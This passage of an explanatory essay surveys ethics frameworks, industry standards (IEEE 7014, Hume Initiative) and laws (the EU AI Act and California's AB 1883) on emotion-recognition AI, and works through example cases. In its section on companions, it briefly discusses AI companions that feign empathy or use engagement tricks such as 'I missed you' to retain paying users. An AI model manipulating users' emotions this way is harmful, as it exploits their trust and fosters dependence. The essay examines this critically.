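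Mohammad takes the conflict of interest most seriously. He warns about "ethics washing", or attention to ethics for the sake of appearances, and doesn't want any single ethics sheet to become the authority on a task. Large community efforts tend to keep only the points that nobody disputes, so he prefers several sheets by different groups, including people the technology affects. A trade union, for example, could write one for call centres. The union would probably ask better questions about pay than a vendor would, but the employer could still ignore the sheet.

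### Chatbots that infer emotion along the way

The three frameworks appeared before ChatGPT made general chatbots popular, and Ong explicitly leaves out AI that expresses emotion. A chatbot can respond to a user's mood from the wording of a message, without a separate emotion product, label or score. Some of the guidelines then have nothing to apply to, since a user can't delete a reading that nobody recorded. It is also hard for a developer to specify the purpose of a system that people use for almost everything.

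The advice to avoid emotion labels also works less well for chatbots. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a stress app could tell users that their bodies have changed and let them decide what the change means, instead of telling them they are stressed. A chatbot that softens its tone also avoids the label, but it doesn't tell the user what it detected, so the user has nothing to interpret or dispute.

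Mohammad's sheet has held up best, partly because it is about text. Mohammad notes that a chatbot has to gauge users' emotions to avoid hurting the user, and that a company could use the same ability to sell things to people when they are sad. Mohammad also wants artificial agents to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation. Hernandez and colleagues anticipated that users of emotional support apps might rely on them when they need a trained counsellor.

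Newer work deals with chatbots directly. Chavan and colleagues, whose report covers simulated empathy, recommend measures such as transparency, certification and human oversight. *EthicMind* (2026) describes a framework that guides a chatbot's replies by weighing ethical risks and planning an empathetic response. The framework could help a chatbot answer a distressed user well, but it doesn't settle who may see what the chatbot has inferred or what they may do with it.

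Ong's division of duties still helps when a manager pastes a month of call transcripts into a general chatbot and asks which workers sounded angry. The manager's company becomes the operator, although it never bought an emotion product, and under Ong's rule it needs proof from the developer that the chatbot can do this accurately for the company's own staff. The developer is unlikely to test the chatbot's accuracy for one call centre. Without that proof, the manager shouldn't act on the answer, but the workers may never find out that anyone asked.

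## Standards and guidelines from industry and professional bodies

The employer in the invented call centre could ignore all three research frameworks because they are not binding. Guidelines from professional bodies and companies are also voluntary, but they can come to limit what companies do. A buyer can write a technical standard into a contract, a regulator can refer to it, and a supplier can refuse to sell software for a use that its own guidelines rule out.

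### Ethically Aligned Design

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, began in 2016 with *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long report on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. IEEE (2023) reports that more than 700 volunteers worked on the report's three versions. Calvo and Peters, in *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology*, report 250 contributors to the second version, released in December 2017. That version includes a draft chapter on affective computing, which gives committee members' own opinions rather than IEEE's position.

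In the affective computing chapter, the committee first asks designers to allow for cultural differences in small talk, personal space, eye contact, gestures and facial expressions. A thumbs-up, for example, means approval in some countries but is an insult in others. The committee also warns that a system trained on faces from one culture may not work in another. It recommends keeping culturally sensitive behaviour separate from the rest of the program so that a local team can change it, much as software firms do when they translate menus. The 2019 edition calls for cultural "add-ons" that engineers can switch on and off.

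This helps with misreadings but doesn't settle whose norms the software should enforce. *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (Greene, 2020) reported that McDonald's was using facial analysis in its Japanese restaurants to detect whether staff smiled at customers. A Japanese add-on might recognise a polite smile more reliably, which would help the restaurant enforce a rule that its staff didn't choose. The committee wants systems to reflect the values of the people they interact with, but the cashier, the customer and the manager who pays for the software may have different values.

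Adapting to local norms can also mean adapting to bad ones. If customers expect women to smile more than men, a well-adapted system would give a woman a lower score than a man for the same expression. The committee says that intimate systems must not contribute to sexism, but it doesn't explain what designers should do when this rule conflicts with a community's values.

The chapter also covers simulated emotion. It would require people to opt in before a system nudges them (subtly steers their behaviour). It accepts deception that benefits the person deceived, for example in elder care, provided that the designer justifies it, an outside authority approves it and the user opts in. The last condition is hard to meet in dementia care, because people with advanced dementia can't give informed consent and those who still can may not need to be deceived. Asking people early in the illness might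 solve this, though they could feel differently later.

Another recommendation is that companies shouldn't market AI as a person. McStay notes that the makers of Nomi, a companion app, advertise it as having "a soul". That seems to break the recommendation, but the chapter gives nobody the power to stop it.

### From advice to a standard

In 2019 IEEE approved a project to write a formal standard. IEEE's standards state requirements using "shall", while its recommended practices use "should". Companies can choose whether to claim that they follow a standard, but those that do must meet its requirements.

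IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014-2024) took five years to develop and is free to download because sponsors cover the cost. The IEEE P7014 Working Group, which wrote it, says it covers systems that identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. It applies from a system's development to its decommissioning, and its stated purpose includes protecting users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

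The group had 28 voting members and 85 interested participants at the end of 2020. In *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (Technology and Society, 2021), the group admits that it never settled whether ethical questions have universal answers. It therefore chose not to prescribe one correct set of ethics, and combined requirements with self-assessment tools for developers. It also recognized that guidance too open to interpretation might "lack teeth" or serve as "ethical whitewashing".

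While the standard was still a draft, Ben Bland, the group's chair, described its main concerns in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* They included meaningful consent, limits on the use of intimate data, cultural bias and human rights. Bland also wrote that makers must explain to anyone affected how a system selects emotional data, builds a model of someone's state and acts on it.

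In the call centre, this would entitle both the worker and the employer to an explanation. The developer could explain how the software produces the score, but the employer set the bonus rule, so a full explanation would have to come from both companies. The worker would then understand why they lost the bonus, which would help them appeal but wouldn't give them a right to refuse the scoring.

### Companions that appear to care

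According to Bakir and McStay's *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (2024), the 2024 standard focuses mainly on systems that read faces and other bodily signals. By the time the standard appeared, people were confiding in general chatbots, so IEEE approved a companion document in February 2026, the *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014.1, 2026). It covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants, agents and similar partners.

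Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University and director of its Emotional AI Lab, chaired the group of about 70 people who wrote the document, with the lab's support. The lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* presents the document as an international standard with 29 recommendations. The document is officially a recommended practice, so its advice is weaker than the word "standard" suggests.

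The document depends on a distinction between weak and strong empathy. Weak empathy means sensing and judging someone's emotional state and responding to it. Strong empathy adds fellow-feeling and a sense of responsibility for the other person. Technology has emulated empathy when it has only the weak kind but appears to have the strong kind. The main harm the group identifies is that users confuse the weak kind with the strong.

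McStay and Vian Bakir found this confusion when they surveyed 1,009 UK teenagers who used AI companions in 2025. Nearly a quarter believed that AI can feel. Under the recommendations, an app should explain weak empathy when a user signs up, repeat the explanation in long sessions and mark replies that simulate support. These measures would tell users more than a label saying "this is AI". But the other three-quarters already knew that AI can't feel, and trials with adults suggest that people can become attached even when they know this.

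The group also recommends detecting early signs of dependency and guiding distressed users towards human help, which would again mean collecting more emotional data.

The advice against engagement tricks is easier to apply, because a tester could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how apps respond when users say goodbye. Most of the apps they studied would have failed it.

Deception is harder to judge. In a paper funded by a UK Responsible AI award, Bakir and McStay argue that it is sometimes acceptable for an AI partner to signal empathy it lacks, but not if this betrays the user's trust or the company's duty to act in the user's interests. A companion that says "I'm so sorry" to a grieving user might meet this standard, but one that says "I missed you" to bring back a paying customer would not. The same words could be acceptable or not depending on why the company uses them, so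 a regulator would need to see the company's internal documents as well as the chat.

The group also addressed "ghostbots", which imitate dead people. In the University of Winchester's *Alex helps design ethical standards to protect public* (2026), contributor Alexander Laffer suggests a waiting period before anyone can create one, to protect grieving people.

IEEE tried to include views from outside the West. IEEE's *Ethics and Empathy-Based Human-AI Partnering* (2024) reports on two workshops in Tokyo that gathered Japanese and regional opinions. But McStay told IEEE that membership remained uneven across the world, partly because only very committed volunteers join calls in the middle of the night.

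### Questions instead of rules

Gretchen Greene wrote the 2020 report for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies and partly funded by its corporate members. Greene had spoken to more than 200 people, mostly in the United States and Britain. They didn't agree on which ethical questions to ask about affective computing or how to answer them, so Greene published about 40 questions for discussion.

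A system can threaten privacy without learning who anyone is. In 2017, a billboard in London's Piccadilly Circus chose advertisements partly by the apparent age, gender and mood of passers-by. In a crowd, nobody can tell whose face prompted the advertisement. But suppose a similar screen in a nearly empty shop shows a sad-looking customer an advertisement for a depression helpline. The shop assistant may guess why it appeared, even though the system has stored no name.

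Greene also asks when the best interests of the data subject are the right standard. One planned wearable would combine heart-rate data with the wearer's calendar to identify which meetings or colleagues cause stress. This might help the wearer, but a colleague who chairs the budget meeting could get a reputation for causing stress, even though that colleague never wore a sensor. A test that counts only benefits to the subject, such as Ong's, would miss that harm.

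The most important question is whether society should avoid some uses completely. Greene leaves it open, so a company could discuss every question sincerely and still sell whatever it liked.

A year earlier, McStay and the technology researcher Pamela Pavliscak had published *Emotional Artificial Intelligence: Guidelines for Ethical Use*, a checklist that groups its advice under personal, relationship and societal headings. One of its points is that past expressions don't always predict future feelings. This counts against a proposal in a Walmart patent, described by Greene, to estimate shoppers' annoyance from checkout cameras and combine it with their purchase history. A shopper who scowled because of a toothache might still be classed as irritable a month later.

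### The Hume Initiative's two lists

The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* do rule out some uses. The Initiative is a nonprofit linked to Hume AI, which sells emotion AI. Its ethics committee developed six principles: beneficence, emotional primacy, scientific legitimacy, inclusivity, transparency and consent. The Initiative used these to list the uses it supports if developers reduce the risks, and the categories it will never support. It asks developers to contact it about any use that isn't on the supported list.

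Bland, by contrast, explains in Pondering AI's *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland* why it is difficult to draw clear red lines around the technology. The Hume Initiative's approach has the advantage that developers can find out before starting work whether a product is unacceptable. But an organisation with ties to a seller has a reason to draw lines that rule out other companies' products rather than the seller's.

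The consent principle would be demanding if companies took it seriously. A Walgreens shop in Chicago tested drink coolers with cameras that estimated customers' age, gender, gaze and emotional response, and used the results to choose advertisements. A customer who reaches for a drink hasn't agreed to this. The shop could ask first, but few people would read a consent form before buying a drink, so in practice the principle would rule out the emotional analysis.

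The Hume Initiative also recommends measuring wellbeing when weighing a product's harms and benefits, and points out that emotion AI offers new ways to do so. This is sensible only if the measure is independent of the product. A companion app that used its own emotion readings to show that users were happier would be relying on the proxies whose validity is in doubt. Even accurate readings might record only a brief improvement in mood.

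The guidelines apply to technology "explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion". A general chatbot that learned to sound sympathetic from its training data might therefore fall outside them. IEEE 7014.1 is better on this point because it covers general-purpose products that companies market as assistants or companions.

### What companies withdrew

In the best-known case of a company giving up emotion recognition, Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotions from faces. It closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Microsoft said that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, that the inferences might not hold across uses, regions and groups of people, and that the feature raised privacy concerns. It kept the technology for limited accessibility purposes, such as an app that describes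 their surroundings to blind people.

No law forced Microsoft to do this, so it is the best evidence that voluntary restraint can remove a product from sale. Microsoft also went further than Hernandez and colleagues' guidelines, which did not prohibit any uses. But ethics may not have been its only reason. Fourteen months earlier, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, which included special duties for emotion recognition, and an unreliable feature can damage a company's reputation. HireVue had already dropped facial analysis for a practical reason.

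Other companies, such as Imentiv AI, still sell emotion recognition, and Microsoft itself has filed a patent for recording expressions in meetings. General products now have emotional features too. Bakir and McStay cite a report that GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, could speak with empathic inflections that conveyed a strong sense of emotion. A decision to stop labelling faces does not cover a voice assistant that adjusts its tone to the user's.

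### Do voluntary guidelines hold off the law?

Critics argue that voluntary guidelines protect the market from regulation. When legislators propose a ban, a company can point to its principles, and the legislators may decide that the industry is dealing with the problem. Defenders reply that legislation is slow, and that standards can set testable requirements that lawmakers can later adopt.

IEEE approved its standards at about the same time as the laws on emotion AI, or later. Its board approved the 2024 standard on 20 May, one day before EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act, which bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. California's governor signed the state's companion law four months before IEEE approved 7014.1, and New York already required companion apps to remind users that the program can't feel human emotion. The guidelines didn't prevent these laws,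 although nobody knows whether stricter laws would have passed without them.

Standards can make a vague law easier to apply. A proposed European rule would ban simulating relationships in ways likely to create dependence, but it leaves regulators to work out what to look for. They could check whether an app follows IEEE's advice to explain its limits at sign-up and again during long sessions. But IEEE's advice to "detect early signs of dependency" is no easier to test than the law itself.

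A standard can also help either side in court. The Emotional AI Lab recommends IEEE 7014.1 to courts as evidence of reasonable design, and to companies as a way to reduce legal risk. Suppose a family sues the maker of a companion app that kept their son talking every night. The family could cite the standard if the app never explained its limits, but the company could cite it in its defence if the app gave every recommended explanation and the son became dependent anyway. This protection would be less worrying if courts treated the standard as a minimum rather than as proof of reasonable care.

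In *Emulated Empathy*, McStay (2025) argues for combining voluntary standards with regulatory safeguards. A year later, McStay conceded much of the critics' case by writing that a standard "counts for little" until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, procurement requirements or compliance guidance. In countries whose governments don't plan detailed AI laws, a company that ignores the standard may face no penalty.

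The table compares these guidelines with the research frameworks. The entries for the two IEEE standards are based on their official scope and their working groups' descriptions.

| Framework | Personal | Interpersonal | Societal | Covers simulation? | Allows a verdict of non-use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong | yes | little | partly, through bias | no | yes, if harms to the subject outweigh benefits |
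| Hernandez and colleagues | yes | little | partly, through bias | little | yes, if it is the wrong tool, but no named bans |
| Mohammad | yes | little | yes | in passing | yes |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, affective computing chapter | yes | yes | yes | yes | for some designs |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | yes | not specified | partly, through bias and rights | yes | not specified, though it covers decommissioning |
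| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | yes | yes | partly, through bias and culture | yes, its main subject | for some designs and content |
| Greene | yes | yes | yes | yes | asks, but doesn't answer |
| McStay and Pavliscak | yes | yes | yes | little | no named bans |
| The Hume Initiative | yes | not specified | partly, through inclusivity | yes, if designed to respond to emotion | yes, through its list of unsupported uses |

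## Whether proxy data can be used responsibly

Most of the guidelines from researchers and industry explain how to build emotion AI well but don't address whether anyone should build it. People who consider that question take roughly four positions. Some reject any inference from outward signs to inner states. Others would allow it under strict conditions. A third group would let software report a smile but not infer happiness from it. A fourth would keep emotion recognition out of particular places, such as work and school, however accurate it becomes.

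### Rejecting the inference

Physiognomy is the practice of judging people's character from their appearance. The Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater popularised it in the 1770s, and a century later the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise born criminals by features such as their jaws. Scientists abandoned it, but Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson argue in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that computer vision is bringing it back. They define physiognomic AI as software that infers or ranks such things as character, capabilities and future prospects from physical or behavioural characteristics, and they want legislators to abolish it.

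On this view, better engineering doesn't help, because if appearance gives no valid access to a person's inner life, a larger dataset only makes a bad inference look more credible. Stark and Hutson also call the practice oppressive and unjust, objecting to ranking people by how they look as well as to the mistakes.

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) tells a similar history, connecting physiognomy to Ekman's photographs and to current products. Crawford also co-founded the AI Now Institute, whose 2019 report is the best-known call for a ban. The report recommended that regulators ban emotion recognition only in important decisions about people's lives and opportunities. This would cover its use in job interviews but not by a cinema comparing two trailers.

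Lavater's contemporary Georg Christoph Lichtenberg drew a distinction in 1778 that weakens the comparison with physiognomy. He mocked physiognomy, which reads character from fixed features, but took seriously what he called pathognomy, the reading of passing emotions from a moving face. Emotion recognition is mostly pathognomy. The evidence for it is weak, but a correlation of about 0.3 between expressions and feelings is stronger evidence than Lombroso had for linking jaws to criminality.

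Stark and Hutson could reply that operators rarely stop at the passing emotion. Kim describes a job candidate who was nervous for the length of an interview and was rejected as someone who lacked enthusiasm. An employer who judges what sort of worker somebody is from a few minutes of facial movement has gone from pathognomy to physiognomy. So the charge is fair against many uses of the technology, though it doesn't show that every reading of an expression is bogus.

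### Use under conditions

Ong, and Hernandez and colleagues, would allow emotion recognition under certain conditions. The four most important are that independent evidence shows the proxy supports the claim for the people in question, a mistake would do the subject little harm, the subject has freely agreed, and a person with authority to change the result hears any appeal.

The case for this position is that refusing every proxy would also harm people. A resident with advanced dementia may be in pain and unable to say so. Even without software, a carer will guess from the resident's face, and a tested tool might improve the guess.

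The conditions conflict with organisations' reasons for buying the software. An employer pays for an anger score because it will change a decision about somebody, and the more it changes that decision, the higher the stakes. An app that privately tells a user that their own voice has risen meets all four conditions fairly easily, but far fewer companies can make money from it.

Conditions can also stop being met after approval, as when the bank in Ong's example finds a second use for its customers' emotional data. Regulators could check again whenever the purpose changes, but they would first have to learn of the change, which the operator has no reason to report.

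### Reporting the smile and leaving out the feeling

In *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions*, Bryant and Howard compare four approaches for designers of social robots, which interact with people in settings such as classrooms and clinics.

Under ethical non-use, the robot doesn't analyse facial expressions. This removes the risks, but people may find the robot socially inept. Under visible cue perception, the robot can respond to a smile or a frown but is not allowed to conclude that the person is happy or angry. Necessary informed consent lets the robot interpret expressions only after the user opts in, so a patient might allow it during a therapy session and refuse it the rest of the time. Consent is hard to manage when other people keep walking into the room. Under contextual appropriateness, psychologists, lawyers and ethicists write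 guidelines that the robot uses to decide when to analyse faces, without asking each time. Bryant and Howard think this may work in a research setting with a known group of users but may be impossible to extend to the outside world.

They rate each approach for four risks.

| Risk | Non-use | Visible cues | Informed consent | Contextual appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of privacy | low | low | low | medium |
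| Algorithmic bias | low | medium | medium | low |
| Misuse of data | low | medium | low | low |
| Mismanaged consent | low | medium | low | medium |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and some are generous. Contextual appropriateness is rated low-risk for bias because of safeguards that Bryant and Howard themselves call difficult. Non-use inevitably gets the best ratings, because the table covers risks but not benefits. More surprisingly, visible cue perception, which Bryant and Howard present as a middle ground, has the most medium ratings.

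Still, reporting only the cue produces claims that others can check. Anyone with the video can confirm that the customer's brow lowered at 10:42, but they can't confirm in the same way that the customer was angry. Developers can also build this restriction into the software by training it on facial movements without emotion labels.

But the restriction applies to the software, and the person who reads its output can ignore it. Bryant and Howard acknowledge that operators can use visible cues as proxies for emotion, mood or personality. A restaurant that ranks its waiters by smiles per hour will produce the same ranking, and the same pay, as one that calls the figure "happiness", so the more accurate label does not help the waiter who smiles least. Narrower claims therefore protect people only when the operator needs to know only the cue itself, as when a robot stops talking because the listener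 has turned away.

### Keeping it out of some places

Prégent argues for restriction because even accurate readings can spoil apologies and reassurance. The argument about unequal power also applies to accurate readings, since some facts about how a worker feels are none of the employer's business. There is a precedent in US federal law, which has barred most private employers from using lie-detector tests since 1988 but exempts government employers.

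The main problem with this approach is that places are crude categories. A ban at work covers the secret anger score, but it could also cover glasses that help an autistic employee follow a meeting, unless legislators make an exception. A shop barred from scanning its cashiers may still be free to scan everyone who queues at the till. The European and Californian laws also show that supporters would not be quite right to reply that a workplace rule is easy to understand and that an inspector can enforce it without first settling what anger is.

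### What European law bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell systems for this purpose and to organisations that use them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

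The Act's preamble gives two reasons. One is doubt about the science, since such systems are unreliable and expressions vary with culture and situation. The other is the imbalance of power at work and in education.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data from faces, voices and ways of moving. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the same limit to it. On this reading, the ban covers inferring an employee's mood from the rhythm of their typing but not from the words they typed. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

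The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include recruitment, and the exceptions narrowly. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a shop can't use it to prevent theft. The medical exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring or software that looks for burnout or depression among staff. Under the guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its workers' anger by voice, but not its customers' anger.

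The preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. And it excludes the detection of an obvious expression, gesture or tone, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. This is very close to Bryant and Howard's visible cue approach, but it sensibly considers how the detection is used as well as how it is labelled.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, test accuracy and design for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers stand-alone systems in biometrics, employment, education and migration, and mentions a grace period for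 some existing systems. The amendment did not weaken the ban at work and in schools, and it added two prohibitions covering AI-generated intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

Under Article 50, operators also have to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, except in some lawful uses against crime. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty applies to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones by 2 December 2026.

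Digital rights groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, had asked for a general ban on emotion recognition, and they have good grounds for saying that loopholes remain. Police and border forces can still use it, although they hold more power over people than most employers do. The ban is also limited to biometric data. It would be illegal for a call centre in Lyon to score its workers' voices for anger and set their bonuses accordingly, but the ban would not apply if it scored transcripts of the same calls instead. The text system would probably still be high-risk, because the Act separately covers AI that evaluates workers' performance, so it would face paperwork and oversight from December 2027 rather than a prohibition.

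The call centre could also score only the customers' emotions and dock the pay of any worker whose customers end the call angry. This scheme would not use the worker's own feelings, so the ban would not clearly cover it, and it may be even less fair than the original scheme.

### California's rule for employers

Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law doesn't specify a start date. California laws without one generally take effect on 1 January of the following year (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*), so employers should expect to comply from 1 January 2027.

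The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Surveillance tools include anything that collects employees' communications or behaviour by means other than a person's direct observation. The law therefore applies even without biometric data, so a call centre in Fresno couldn't escape it by scoring transcripts instead of voices, as the one in Lyon might. Public employers have to comply too.

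The law is narrower in other ways. It protects employees but doesn't mention job applicants, whom the Commission's guidelines do protect. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in April also covered independent contractors, and would have banned inferences from a person's gait and inferences about legally protected activity, such as organising a union. Local government employers objected that a broad reading could outlaw security cameras and key fobs. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators narrowed it to emotional states and neural data.

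The safety clause is hard to interpret. In April, the bill allowed safety tools only if they made no inferences about emotion. A later version exempted safety uses outright. The final text permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if they do neither of the prohibited things. An employer could read this as permission to detect anger to prevent violence. A union could answer that the condition at the end applies to safety tools too, as it did in April. The employer's reading fits the word "otherwise" better, but it would create a large loophole, since almost any employer can describe anger as a safety problem. A separate exemption covers aircraft development and defence work, where federal law or a federal contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

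An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation, but the text doesn't settle what counts as a single violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* notes that the total could be large if each employee, use or incident counts separately. If every scored call were a violation, a worker who takes 400 calls a month would expose the employer to penalties of up to $200,000 a month, whereas the penalty would be less than many monthly bonuses if the whole scheme counted as one violation.

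The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and courts can order an employer to stop. Workers can't rely on being able to sue, because the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that the Senate removed that right. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, which may lead to arguments in court.

Newsom also signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. From July 2027, a person will have to corroborate such decisions. SB 947 sets a condition on use, whereas AB 1883 bans the emotional inference itself, so California has adopted two of the four positions.

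### Four cases

None of the researchers judged the four systems below, so the verdicts are inferences from their positions.

| System | Rejection | Conditional use | Narrower claims | Restriction by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-fatigue alarm | allow: closed eyes aren't a feeling | allow if tests show it works | allow: report "eyes closed" | allow for safety, not for appraisals |
| Video job interview | forbid | forbid in practice | forbid if employers rank by the cue | forbid, even if accurate |
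| Suicide-risk flag from text | unclear: words aren't looks | allow if it leads to an offer of help | respond to the words, don't score | depends on who receives it |
| Anonymous audience survey | forbid in principle | allow with notice and consent | allow: count smiles | allow |

The fatigue alarm causes the least disagreement, because it doesn't need to infer a feeling. Stark and Hutson's definition includes inferences about capabilities, so a strict reader might apply it to the alarm, but the alarm can rely on the simple fact that drivers can't see the road with their eyes shut. European law doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, and Californian courts may well agree. Problems start if a haulage firm keeps records of the alarms and uses them to choose whom to dismiss, or if the manufacturer adds a warning for angry drivers.

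All of these positions reject using the software in the job interview, but for different reasons. Stark and Hutson reject ranking candidates by their faces. Under the conditional position, the use is unacceptable because the stakes are high and applicants can't safely refuse. Renaming "enthusiasm" as "smiles per minute" doesn't solve the problem if the employer still sorts candidates by it. The EU ban covers this use, but in California the employer may be able to use the software on applicants until it hires them.

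The suicide-risk flag is the hardest case. Suppose a messaging service has 100,000 users, 50 of whom are in immediate danger. Its software flags 40 of the 50, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 1,000 people, so about 4 per cent of the flags are right. If the service responds to a flag by showing a helpline number, the 1,000 lose almost nothing and some of the 40 may get help. If it responds by sending police to the user's home, there will be about 25 needless visits for every visit to someone in danger, and some of those visits will go badly.

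A narrower version would respond only to what people say explicitly, for example by asking directly about a message in which someone says they want to die. This is easier to justify but would miss people who only hint at it. Who runs the system also matters, because somebody who writes to a crisis line wants the reader to notice, while an employee writing to a colleague doesn't expect the personnel department to. The EU's ban wouldn't protect the employee because text isn't biometric, though data protection law also applies. In California, the employee's protection would depend partly on how courts interpret the safety clause.

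The audience survey shows why a poor measure of individuals can still be useful for a group. Suppose two cinemas each show a different trailer to 1,000 viewers. The first trailer amuses 50 per cent of its audience and the second 30 per cent. The software detects amusement in 60 per cent of the amused viewers and wrongly detects it in 20 per cent of the rest. It will report about 40 per cent amused for the first trailer (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 32 per cent for the second (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2). The software ranks the trailers correctly, although it measures a gap of about 8 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

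This works only if the errors are similar in both cinemas. If the better trailer is darker and the camera picks up half as many expressions, its figure falls to 20 per cent and the ranking reverses. The studio could avoid this by asking viewers which trailer they liked. Stark and Hutson's principle still counts against the cameras, but AI Now's 2019 recommendation does not, because nobody makes an important decision about any viewer. In the EU, the cinema would probably have to tell its audience about the analysis, and it could not use the same system on its ushers.

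### Which disagreements more evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could find out whether fatigue alarms prevent crashes or drivers learn to ignore them, and whether contacting people after a suicide-risk flag helps them. They could also check how often operators of low-stakes systems later use the data for something else. If most do, supporters of conditional use would have to give up much of their position. If hardly any do, the case for banning the audience survey would be much weaker.

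No amount of evidence would settle other disputes. Suppose a video interview system read enthusiasm perfectly in candidates of every background, and enthusiastic candidates performed better in the job. Someone who objected only to bad science would have to withdraw the objection. A supporter of conditional use would still ask about consent and appeals, but might accept the system if candidates had a real alternative. Prégent would still object over what employers are entitled to know.

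The suicide-risk flag involves both kinds of disagreement. People can disagree about the facts, such as whether the software makes 25 mistakes for each correct flag or only 5. Even if they agree on every figure, they can disagree about how many unwanted police visits are justified to reach one person in danger.

People may also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. AI Now wanted companies to stop using emotion recognition in important decisions, while many companies would prefer to sell it until someone demonstrates harm. When the evidence is thin, the outcome often depends on which side has to prove its case. Where the burden should fall depends partly on how bad a mistake in each direction would be, and partly on whether the people harmed by mistakes chose to take the risk.

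The laws also combine factual and moral objections. The AI Act's preamble cites both unreliable science and unequal power, and the Californian committee called the practices in its bill "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". If engineers made the readings reliable, sellers would argue that the scientific objection no longer applied, and legislators would have to decide whether the concerns about power and invasiveness were enough on their own.
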